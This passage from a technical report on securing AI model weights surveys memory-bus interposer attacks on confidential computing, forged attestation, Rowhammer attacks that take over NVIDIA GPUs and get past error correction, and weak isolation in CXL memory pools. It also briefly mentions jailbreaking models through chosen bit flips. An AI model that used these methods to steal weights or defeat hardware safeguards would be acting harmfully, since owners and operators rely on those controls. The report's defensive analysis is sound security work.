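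AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. If a combined system kept some of a model's weights in ROM and the rest in HBM, the owner would still need to control writes to the HBM.

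## What can someone with physical access still do?

Someone who can open a server can attach a device to the wires between its chips. Page tables, the IOMMU and NVIDIA's firewall can't stop this, because they check requests for data, and a device on the wires can read data without requesting it. Only encryption protects the data in transit. Since 2025, researchers have defeated the memory encryption in Intel and AMD server processors with home-made devices that cost $1,000 or less. These devices can't read HBM, but NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the same processors, so the attacks also endanger weights meant for its GPUs.

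### Memory slots, PCIe links and HBM

Host memory is the easiest to reach. It comes on modules that technicians can replace in minutes, and an attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot.

The weights also cross the PCIe link between host and GPU. Hermes, the older attack that rebuilt neural networks from this traffic, uses a snooping device on the link. According to Jain and colleagues, the attacker needs no software on the victim's machine and leaves no trace in its logs. But an inference server usually sends the weights over PCIe only when it loads the model, so the device has to be in place by then. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts this traffic, which should stop Hermes, but Jain and colleagues write that most inference still runs without that mode.

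HBM doesn't plug into a slot, and reaching its wires means opening the chip package, which will probably destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues warn of hardware probes on HBM but don't demonstrate one.

Attacks on simpler chips show that a chip can still work after its package is opened. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so someone who removes a chip's lid and grinds down its back can see the transistors switch. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a researcher who used optical probing to recover part of the configuration data from an older AMD programmable chip. An accelerator would be much harder to attack this way. The attacker could practise on purchased chips, but only the victim's chips hold the weights, and HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

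| Exposed point | What the attacker has to do | Data on an ordinary server | Data with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory module | Fit an interposer in the slot | Usually plaintext | Ciphertext, which repeats when the data repeats |
| PCIe link | Insert a snooping device | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| HBM | Open the chip package without destroying the chip | Plaintext | Plaintext on Hopper, probably also on Blackwell |

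### How TEE.fail extracted keys

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) reported the first interposer attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. The team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

Their device only records traffic, and the data it captures is encrypted. Because the encryption is deterministic, an attacker can still build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to data, as long as the data has few possible values. Weights are a poor target for this, because each 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights and has far too many possible values to list.

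Cryptographic keys are easier to recover. A program that signs a message looks up entries in a small table, and its choice of entries depends on the secret key. Chuang and colleagues identified the entries by their ciphertexts and worked out the key. For Intel's attestation software, they needed to observe only one signature.

The attacker also has to control the host's operating system, because the device sees only one of the 16 or more memory channels in a TDX server, and the operating system decides which data goes there. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

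On Intel servers, the researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation reports. The servers had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so an owner checking for missing security updates would have found none. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. That key belonged to a program in the VM and was not AMD's own attestation key. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a device on the memory wires can still read it.

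### Why this undermines the GPU's protection

With Intel's attestation key, an attacker can sign a report for a confidential VM that doesn't exist. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* cites researchers who say these VMs are the trust anchor for NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. A genuine GPU report proves that a protected GPU exists somewhere, but the owner relies on the VM's report to know what software is using it.

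Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX VMs. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run a notebook server and the front end of a language model without TEE protection, and both still passed attestation.

A model owner's key service could fail in the same way, although the researchers did not use the attack to steal a secret model. The service could receive a forged report on a VM and a genuine report on a GPU elsewhere. Both signatures would be valid, so the service would release the key, and the attacker could decrypt the weights in ordinary memory. The GPU's firewall would not prevent this because the weights never have to enter a protected GPU.

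An attacker can extract an attestation key from a server they bought, without entering the owner's datacentre, and use it to sign reports on any processor. A key service that accepts any genuine, updated Intel machine is therefore vulnerable to anyone who can buy one and obtain both a GPU attestation and the encrypted weights.

### Attacks that alter memory

TEE.fail followed two attacks on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, also read ciphertext. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, altered the traffic with an interposer that redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel and AMD had blocked the same team's earlier BadRAM attack in software, but KU Leuven said Battering RAM exploited a weakness in the hardware itself.

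DDR5 sends commands in a different format, which makes that redirection impractical. In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues demonstrated another way to alter memory. Their interposer interferes with DDR5's error handling so that a memory module discards a write without the processor detecting the loss. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and these processors accept it as current because their encryption has no freshness check.

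| Attack | Memory | Approximate cost of the device | Effect on memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Reads it |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects addresses |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads it |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Drops writes |

Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two DDR4 devices.

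DDRop was most effective against Intel TDX. TDX's trusted firmware prepares a new page table by filling it with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory earlier, and the attacker's VM can then access any physical address.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to switch a victim's VM into debug mode, in which the hypervisor can read its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the VM's attestation status did not change. An attacker could copy the weights while the VM is loading them, or steal the keys for the VM's encrypted link to the GPU.

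The researchers also started their own VM and replaced its recorded fingerprint with that of a legitimate program. The TDX firmware then produced a valid attestation report for the VM. An attacker's VM could use such a report to request the decryption key for a model. TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks blocks the debug attack but not this forgery. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the impact on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited.

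### What the chipmakers say

Intel and AMD do not treat these attacks as flaws in their products. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel likewise kept its existing exclusion of physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies also said DDRop was out of scope as a physical attack, according to SC Media. Software updates can't fix the problem in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption engine through microcode, the low-level code that a processor maker can update after sale.

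The researchers reply that many customers use confidential computing because they don't trust the machine's operator, who has physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might get access: rogue technicians and contractors, people who handle the hardware in transit, and governments that can compel a datacentre to cooperate. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation.

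The vendors had documented this exclusion, so the attacks don't contradict an explicit promise. But the exclusion matters much more when a $159 device is enough to exploit it. A model owner who rents servers should treat confidential computing as protection against a remote administrator, and assume that a technician who can open the server can get past it with the administrator's help.

### Proving who runs the machine

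In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Intel's SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

The alternative is to check that a machine belongs to an organisation with good physical security. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner sign a certificate containing the processor's unique ID. Before releasing a key, the verifier compares that ID with the one in the processor's attestation. AMD has a similar system for registered cloud providers, in which the key that signs attestation reports identifies the provider.

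Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the owner-certificate method to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. In tests on cloud servers with Intel processors, it added about 5 milliseconds to attestation. It should still work if an attacker has stolen an attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificates tie that key to the processor it came from. A report forged with a key from the attacker's own server would contain an ID that isn't on the owner's list.

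This would stop an attacker who attests from a purchased server, so model owners have good reason to require it now. It wouldn't stop a technician inside an approved datacentre, a case Sakurai explicitly excludes.

Intel announced changes to its confidential computing products in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists trusted connections to other devices, better attestation and post-quantum cryptography as additions to TDX. Intel gave no dates for them, and none would by itself detect stale data in memory.

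### The SL5 tamper requirement

The SL5 draft does include physical attackers. Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection wherever an accelerator has confidential data in plaintext, not only around the component that stores its keys. On a current GPU, this means the compute cores and the HBM. A chip that encrypted its HBM would confine the plaintext to a smaller area, which should be easier to protect.

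The draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation. For example, sensors could detect an attempt to open the package, and the chip could then erase its sensitive data. Chipmakers would have to use anti-tamper technology throughout design, manufacturing and integration, because someone who alters a chip in the factory could install a backdoor that bypasses every later protection. Buyers would inspect critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

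The draft also requires at least two people with the highest internal clearance to be present in the secure area at all times and to escort anyone without that clearance. It requires shielding against radio emissions for the racks that hold the most sensitive weights.

Accelerators that meet the draft's other requirements would also be much less exposed to TEE.fail. They would prove their identity without relying on the host, and the weights would stay encrypted until they were inside the accelerator. An owner could then encrypt the weights for one particular accelerator, and a forged report about a VM would be useless.

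AMD has announced a commercial product with some of this protection. Its Versal TR chips have a second piece of silicon bonded over the back of the main one. This layer contains sensors for detecting physical attacks, and the chip won't start if someone removes the layer. TechRadar reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027 and that AMD cautions the chips are not tamper-proof. They are programmable chips for uses such as defence and datacentre networking, not the large GPUs that run AI models.

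### Scrambling the weights with CloakLM

Until accelerators have tamper protection, an owner could try to make stolen memory contents harder to use. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to do this. It adds about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM and doesn't require confidential computing.

CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random order, so the sequence of PCIe transfers no longer follows the model's structure. It also scatters the weights across 2 MB pages of GPU memory and can reshuffle those pages while the model is in service. The serving program keeps using the same virtual addresses, which the page table maps to the right pages. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

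Jain and colleagues tested it with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 30 billion weights on L40S GPUs, which use GDDR6 memory rather than HBM.

| Test | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B address ranges in adjacent physical pages | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory dump in about eight hours | 11 GB | No more than about 64 MB |
| Accuracy of a two-category classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | About 90% | About 50%, the same as guessing |
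| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

The memory dump came through a modified NVIDIA driver, and the researchers emulated Hermes by recording transfers in software, so nobody attached a probe in these tests.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the time for each pass through the model. The dummy traffic slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per billion weights, which would add around 80 seconds for our 70-billion-weight model. Shuffling the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Overall performance remained stable when the pages were shuffled every 1,500 passes, but fell with more frequent shuffling.

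The memory-dump result depends on how the attacker tries to put the pages back in order. In the test, the attacker tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which have $32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders, far too many to try. But each 2 MB page still contains about a million 16-bit weights in their original order. An attacker might be able to match pages by their statistical patterns, or compare them with a public model if the stolen one is a modified version of it. The reported tests don't cover these methods.

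A full memory dump could also include the page tables, which record where the scattered pages are. On the GPU that Lin and colleagues studied, the driver keeps these tables in the same memory as the weights. If CloakLM's GPUs do the same, an attacker who finds the tables in the dump can put the pages back together and then only has to work out the order of the layers. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that CloakLM cannot stop an attacker who can read these mappings, but they assume that someone with a raw dump doesn't have them.

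The CloakLM paper describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and accepts that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover some data. By its standard, CloakLM succeeds if rebuilding a stolen model takes more effort than training an equivalent one. An eight-hour test against a brute-force attacker comes nowhere near showing this for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. CloakLM's overhead is low enough to make it worth using against a thief with a partial memory dump and little time, but it is a poor substitute for encrypting the memory.

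## Can bit flips in DRAM defeat the permission checks?

Bit flips can defeat the permission checks on several NVIDIA graphics and workstation cards. An attacker who can run an ordinary program on one of these cards can use an effect called Rowhammer to corrupt the GPU's page tables, then read or change anything in its memory, including model weights. Unlike the attacks on memory wires, this doesn't require opening the server. All the successful attacks have been on cards with GDDR6 memory, which is cheaper than HBM. Researchers who tried the attacks on GPUs with HBM found no flips.

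### How reading one row changes another

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and the capacitors sit in rows of 1 to 2 KB. Reading any part of a row activates the whole row, and each activation lets a little charge leak from the rows beside it. This is normally harmless because the memory refreshes every row, restoring its charge, at least once every 32 milliseconds. But if a program activates the same row thousands of times between refreshes, a capacitor in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit.

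Bits flip more easily in denser DRAM chips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first flip took 139,000 row activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in low-power LPDDR4.

Page tables control which addresses a program may use, but the disturbance from a Rowhammer attack depends only on which cells are close together on the chip. The attacking program reads its own data, so the GPU's memory unit allows every request. These reads can still flip bits in a neighbouring row, which might hold a page table or another customer's weights that the program has no permission to read or write.

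Modern DRAM has a built-in defence called Target Row Refresh. It detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly bypassed it by also reading decoy rows.

### From damaging a model to stealing it

GPUHammer, announced in July 2025, was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The University of Toronto team tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They found eight bit flips in four of its 384 banks (groups of DRAM rows).

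One flip was enough to ruin a model. Across five image classifiers, accuracy fell by between 56% and 80%. The damage was so large because of which bit flipped. A 16-bit weight in the format the researchers used has five exponent bits, which set its scale, and changing the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$. A weight of 0.01 becomes

$$0.01 \times 2^{16} \approx 655$$

which can swamp the other numbers in the calculation.

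The victim's weights must be in the same bank as the attacker's data, which can happen when a cloud service time-shares a GPU between customers. The attacker also needs the right bit of a weight to land on a vulnerable cell. There were only eight such cells in four banks, so the attacker had little choice about what to change.

Three studies in 2026 used bit flips on page tables instead. If a flip changes the physical location in a page-table entry, one of the attacker's own addresses leads to a different page. In these attacks, that page held another of the attacker's page tables, which the attacker could then edit with ordinary writes. The memory unit still checked every request, but it used a table the attacker had written, so bit flips could be used to copy data as well as damage it.

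GDDRHammer, from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech, corrupts the last level of the page table. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, attacks the level above, whose entries point to other tables. Both attacks can then redirect GPU addresses to host memory and take over the whole machine, but only if the IOMMU is off. That is the default BIOS setting, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). A third attack, GPUBreach, gets a root shell even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the host driver trusts.

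The Toronto team followed GPUBreach with a much stronger attack, GPUThor, in a paper for the security conference CCS in November 2026. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of bit flips from all five attacks on the A6000. The team counted GPUThor's flips with error correction off.

| Attack | What it corrupts | Flips per GB on an A6000 | IOMMU setting for host takeover | Shown with error correction on? |
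|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | Model weights | 16 | No takeover shown | No |
| GeForge (2026) | Page directory | 18 | Off | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | Page-table entries | 45 | On or off | No |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | Page-table entries | 758 | Off | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | Page-table entries | 114,488 | On or off, depending on the flip | Yes |

The GDDRHammer figure works out to about 95 flips per bank, although TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives an average of 129. GeForge produced 1,171 flips in total on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, compared with 202 on the A6000.

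### What GPUBreach did with the access

NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables out of reach of this kind of attack. Lin and colleagues found that it packs them into 2 MB regions and puts the first region far from users' data. The driver takes another region only when the first is full, and the new one comes from the memory it also uses for ordinary data, where an attacker might control the neighbouring rows.

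Filling a region with entries for ordinary 2 MB pages would take 256 GB of data, over five times the A6000's memory, because each page needs only a 16-byte entry. Smaller pages need far more entries for the same amount of data. The researchers got the driver to use smaller pages and needed only 1 GB to force it to create a new region.

Once they controlled the page tables, they read a language model's weights from GPU memory. They also took secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography.

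In a sabotage test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and altered a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does much of the matrix arithmetic for neural networks, while its code was in GPU memory. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. Checking only the hashes of the weights would not have detected this, so periodic checks of a running model should also cover the GPU's program code.

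The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to three cloud companies. Google paid them a bounty of $600.

### One, two and three flips

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stopped GPUHammer and the three attacks that followed it. It stores check bits alongside the data and uses them to find and repair errors. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and datacentre products from Volta to Blackwell.

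Many cards run without ECC. On GDDR6 cards, it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. While working on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that had ECC turned off by default.

The usual kind of ECC can correct one flip in a block and detect two. It allows only certain combinations of data and check bits, and any two allowed combinations differ in at least four places. The result of a Rowhammer attack therefore depends on how many flips land in the same block:

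| Flips in a block | Changes needed to restore the original | Changes needed to reach the nearest wrong combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 or more | The hardware repairs the data |
| 2 | 2 | 2 or more | The hardware detects an error but cannot tell which bits flipped |
| 3 | 3 | As few as 1 | The hardware may "repair" the data by flipping a fourth bit |

The third case is the most dangerous, because the GPU records a successful repair and carries on with corrupted data.

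NVIDIA hasn't published its error-correcting code. From the errors they triggered, Lin and colleagues infer that each 16 bytes of data has one byte of check bits. Eight check bits can correct every single flip and detect every double flip in at most 120 bits of data, but 16 bytes is 128 bits. So either NVIDIA's code works differently or it treats some double flips as single ones.

### How GPUThor got past error correction

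The earlier attacks were too weak to flip two bits in the same block often enough to be useful, because they hammered decoy rows about as much as the rows next to their target. Lin and colleagues worked out how the A6000's memory system merges repeated requests, and found that Target Row Refresh acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. They used these findings to hammer the rows next to the target 6.6 times as hard as GPUHammer had.

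With ECC off, four Ampere workstation cards produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per GB, based on four banks of each card. The A5000 was the worst, with about one vulnerable bit in every 23,000. The attack took over an A6000 in 1.1 minutes, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's pattern.

A higher density of flips also gives a saboteur more bits to choose from. *PrisonBreak* (2025), which Lin and colleagues cite, describes jailbreaking language models (getting them to answer requests they should refuse) with at most 25 chosen flips. GPUThor's tests did not include this kind of sabotage.

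Even at this density, the A5000's four banks had only 306 pairs and two triples of flips within the same 16-byte block, out of about 94,000 flips. ECC would therefore repair more than 99% of the flips, but a single unrepaired one can be enough for an attacker.

The A4000, A4500 and A5000 were rented cloud cards whose provider didn't offer ECC, so the researchers tested ECC only on their own A6000. In four banks, they triggered 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it corrected wrongly. They used both types of error to gain root access on the host.

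The triple flip was the simpler case because the GPU kept running, so the researchers could continue with GPUBreach's method. It worked with the IOMMU enabled.

The GPU ends all running programs when it detects a double bit flip, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, and programs can keep using the corrupted data until then. The researchers needed less than a millisecond to give their program root privileges on the host, though this route works only with the IOMMU off. Ten milliseconds is very little time to copy a large model out of GPU memory, but the root access lasts after the GPU stops, so the attacker could take the checkpoint from the server's disk or page cache instead.

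Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the takeover worked with ECC on all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The two triple flips on the A5000 suggest that this card would be vulnerable too. There is evidence of double flips on the A4000 and A4500, but not of triple flips.

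An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service needs much less preparation. On the A6000, GPUThor caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues estimate that repeated attacks would take a cloud server out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective, after the ninth such error in a bank.

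### NVIDIA's revised advice

NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarises it for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but says it isn't a complete defence. It also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU and check that it is working, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. For higher assurance, it recommends its datacentre products. A driver update can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

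According to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host. That claim is true of the double-flip attack but harder to reconcile with the triple-flip attack, which got root access with the IOMMU on.

The IOMMU also does nothing for weights already in GPU memory, so their owner has more to gain from NVIDIA's advice about sharing GPUs.

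### Does this affect HBM or confidential computing?

Large models usually run on accelerators with HBM, and attempts to flip bits in that memory have failed so far. GPUThor produced no flips on an A30, which has HBM2, and GPUHammer had already reported none on an A100. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA's notice also mentions tests on HBM2e that produced no flips. GPUThor also failed on several cards with GDDR memory, including the A10, L4, L40 and the newer Ada generation of workstation cards.

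Rowhammer can flip bits in HBM. Olgun and Osseiran (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, tested six HBM2 chips on programmable circuit boards and found Rowhammer flips. The number of flips varied considerably between chips and between the stacked layers of a single chip. One modern chip had an undocumented defence that tracked rows by how often they were activated. According to the GPUHammer paper, earlier tests found that flips in HBM2 began at around 20,000 activations, which makes HBM2 harder to disturb than DDR4.

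The failed attempts to flip bits in HBM on GPUs are only moderate evidence that HBM is safe. Each type of memory has its own hidden defences, and GPUThor was tuned to those of GDDR6. On the A6000, a GDDR6 card, attacks produced 16 bit flips per GB in 2025 and more than 114,000 per GB a year later. Attacks on HBM could improve similarly, though they would also have to overcome the error correction inside the memory chips of HBM3 and later types.

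Datacentre GPUs since the A100 can limit an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so a double flip needn't crash other programs. But Lin and colleagues say a triple flip would still get past the GPUs' error correction. The A100 would be vulnerable if someone found a way to produce a triple flip in its memory.

None of the cards these teams attacked successfully supports confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced with Hopper. The mode's firewall and encrypted links wouldn't prevent Rowhammer, because the attacking program is already running on the GPU and flips bits inside the GPU's own memory. The mode should still reduce the danger by giving the GPU to a confidential VM that the owner of the weights controls. An attacker would first have to get a program running inside that VM.

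### Moving or protecting the page tables

The driver could block the method that GPUBreach used by keeping page tables permanently away from users' data. It would need to reserve more space for page tables at the start, but even with 4 KB pages, mapping all 48 GB of an A6000 once takes only about 100 MB of entries. The driver would also need to refuse new mappings when the reserved space ran out, because a program can map the same memory many times.

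The reserved area would also need an empty gap on each side. In most of GPUThor's tests, the flips were within 15 rows of a hammered row, counting by address. A gap of 16 rows in every bank would take up at most 12 MB per side. NVIDIA would have to account for how the chip rearranges its rows, since rows with neighbouring addresses may not be physical neighbours.

This would be an easy improvement, and NVIDIA could probably make it in software. But it would protect only the page tables. The weights and the GPU's program code would still be next to other programs' data, so an attacker could damage a model as GPUHammer did.

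Another option is to add an authentication code to the page tables and check it whenever the memory unit fetches an entry from DRAM. Lin and colleagues point to PT-Guard, a 2023 proposal for integrity-protected page tables. The entries for a 140 GB model take up about 1 MB, so an 8-byte code for every 64 bytes would add only 128 KB. A corrupted entry would then cause a fault instead of giving the attacker access, although the attacker could still crash the program. The check needs new hardware, and nobody has measured how much it would slow a GPU. Integrity codes on all of memory would also catch flips in the weights, but they would use more bandwidth, which is already a problem for encrypted memory designs.

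Hardware makers can also try to prevent the flips. One method, Refresh Management, slows access to a heavily used row so that its neighbours have time to recover (Sims, *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*). Some GDDR6X chips use it, which might be why the RTX 4090 resisted GPUThor. But attackers can use Refresh Management itself to create side channels in GPU memory, as Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Not so Refreshing*. A newer method, Per-Row Activation Counting, counts activations separately for each row, so decoys should be much less effective against it.

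Monitoring for a sudden rise in corrected errors can help an operator notice an attack on existing cards, but it isn't reliable enough to use alone. The A6000's error counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip that the hardware wrongly corrects looks like any other corrected error. An ordinary program can also read the counter, so attackers can use it to check when they have flipped a bit.

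The most effective way to protect valuable weights on one of the vulnerable cards is currently to keep other people's programs off it, because all of these attacks require the attacker to run code on the GPU. A dedicated card keeps out hostile co-tenants, but a malicious software package in the owner's own system could still run an attack. The SL5 draft's rule that accelerators may run only signed programs would address that risk too, provided reviewers could recognise a hammering program before signing it.

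## What happens to isolation when several machines share a memory pool?

Isolation becomes coarser when several machines share a memory pool. Standard hardware restricts which hosts can use each part of the pool, but not which programs on those hosts can use it. Each host's operating system controls program access, so an attacker who takes over one host can reach all the shared weights that host can use. Researchers have designed hardware that checks individual programs, but have tested it only in simulation.

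Most current memory pools use Compute Express Link (CXL), a standard that lets a processor access memory in a separate device with the same load and store instructions it uses for its own DRAM.

### Why operators want pooled memory

Memory in one server is often stranded, sitting unused while another server runs short. A pool lets an operator assign spare capacity to whichever host needs it.

AI services can also save memory by using a pool. If 16 servers each keep a 140 GB model in host memory for fast start-up, they use 2.24 TB in total, whereas a shared pool needs only one 140 GB copy. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* presents one such system, CAIRN. The first server to start a model writes its weights to the pool, and the other servers' GPUs copy them by DMA. For a 7-billion-weight model, each server needed only 11.5 MB of files on its own disk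 instead of a 15.2 GB checkpoint.

GPUs read CAIRN's pool at about 22.5 GB/s, compared with 25.3 GB/s for local host memory, so loading 140 GB would take 6.2 seconds instead of 5.5. CAIRN started models four to five times as fast as ServerlessLLM, mainly because the servers also shared compiled code and did some start-up work in advance. Pooling the weights themselves saved little time and mainly freed memory and storage.

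A pool could also hold weights that a model uses only occasionally. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many expert layers, so the rest could stay in the pool until the model needs them. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) similarly proposes a pool for Engram, a memory from which a language model fetches small pieces of data at several layers. But 22.5 GB/s is about 850 times slower than Rubin's HBM, so weights that every token needs should stay in HBM.

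### How a CXL pool works

A CXL memory device contains DRAM, a memory controller and address decoders. Boje (2025), in *Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.mem protocol*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Lübeck, describes how a load reaches it:

1. The processor uses the program's page table to translate the virtual address into a physical one, as it does for local memory.
2. The physical address falls in a range that belongs to the CXL device, so the host sends the request over the CXL link instead of to its own DRAM.
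3. A decoder in the device converts the host's physical address into a location in the device's memory.
4. The device's memory controller reads the data at that location and returns it.

When several hosts use the device, software called a fabric manager assigns parts of its memory to them. *Composable CXL Memory as a Kubernetes-Native Shared Memory for LLM Serving* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a prototype memory device from the storage company Seagate. The system's fabric manager combines free blocks into a region and assigns it to one or more of the device's ports, each of which connects to a host. A privileged program on each host then presents the region as a device file, which other programs can map into their own address space. The researchers gave two hosts the same 512 GiB region. Reading from it took 461–507 nanoseconds, compared with 111 for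 local DRAM.

Bowman, in *Explaining CXL Memory Pooling and Sharing*, distinguishes two ways for hosts to use a CXL memory device. In pooling, each host has its own slice, which the other hosts cannot access. In sharing, several hosts access the same data. Two hosts with separate slices would each need their own copy of a model, while sharing lets one copy serve both. Sharing therefore saves memory but provides weaker isolation than pooling.

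### Two hosts and one model

Suppose hosts A and B can both access a shared memory region that contains a model's weights. The owner wants only one serving program on A to read them. B has access so that it can take over if A fails, but nothing on B should change the weights.

CXL cannot enforce this policy. *Space-Control* (Goswami, Peisert and colleagues, 2026) explains that CXL's permissions apply to a whole host, so every program on an authorised host can potentially use the region. CXL messages contain too little information for a finer check. Each one has an operation, a physical address and a few extra bits, but nothing to identify the virtual machine that sent it, according to Glisse's 2022 talk *CXL Confidential Computing*.

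An attacker who takes over host A's operating system can edit the page tables to map the weights into their own program. The pool receives an ordinary read from host A and returns the data.

An attacker on B can change the weights in much the same way. B's operating system may have mapped them as read-only, but the attacker can remove that restriction and overwrite them. Sundaravarathan, Reisslein and colleagues write in *Extended Description of Controlled Shared Memory (COSM) Isolation* that existing CXL mechanisms let any host with access to a shared region read and write it freely. A's page tables can't prevent this, because B's writes don't pass through A.

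CAIRN relies on software to enforce its rules against such changes. A coordinator program allows only one server to write each entry, and no server may alter an entry once it is complete. These rules prevent cooperating servers from reading inconsistent data, but they would not stop a hostile server that ignored the coordinator and wrote to the pool directly.

Models that are already running would be unaffected, because their weights are in GPU memory, but any server that started the model later would load the altered copy. In a simulated cluster of 16 CAIRN servers, 98% of model starts read their weights from the pool. The pool also contains compiled GPU code, so an attacker could make other servers run malicious programs as well as altered models. Servers should check the weights and the code against signed hashes when they load them. This would detect the changes made on B but would not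 prevent theft through A.

### Link encryption and TEEs

CXL has its own link encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Like the encryption between a confidential VM and its GPU, it hides the data from a probe on the link and lets the receiver detect altered or repeated messages.

IDE protects only one link at a time, as Glisse pointed out. If a request passes through two switches, each switch decrypts it and encrypts it again, so both have access to the plaintext and belong to the trusted computing base. Glisse also warned about the fabric manager, which controls routing and device assignment. IDE also does not protect against a compromised operating system on host A, whose requests enter the encrypted link like any others.

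The CXL standard now includes TSP, a security protocol for TEEs. Goswami and colleagues report that it extends a host's TEE to pooled memory but not to shared memory. A confidential VM could therefore have a private slice of a pool, but confidential VMs on A and B could not share one protected copy of the weights.

Commercial TEEs cannot share protected memory between VMs on different machines because they assign each protected page to a single owner. Each VM also has its own memory key, so if a VM on one machine read ciphertext from a VM on another, it would decrypt it to nonsense. The hardware and firmware that enforce ownership work within one machine, and no equivalent component coordinates them across hosts.

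Even private slices depend on support from the processor. Boje wrote in December 2025 that TDX did not yet support CXL memory.

### Checking each program with Space-Control

Space-Control is a hardware design by Goswami and colleagues that controls access to shared memory by program, even if the operating system is malicious. Each host's processor needs one new unit to identify the running program and another to check its memory requests. The fabric manager keeps a table of permissions in the pool. A serving program would get access to the weights as follows:

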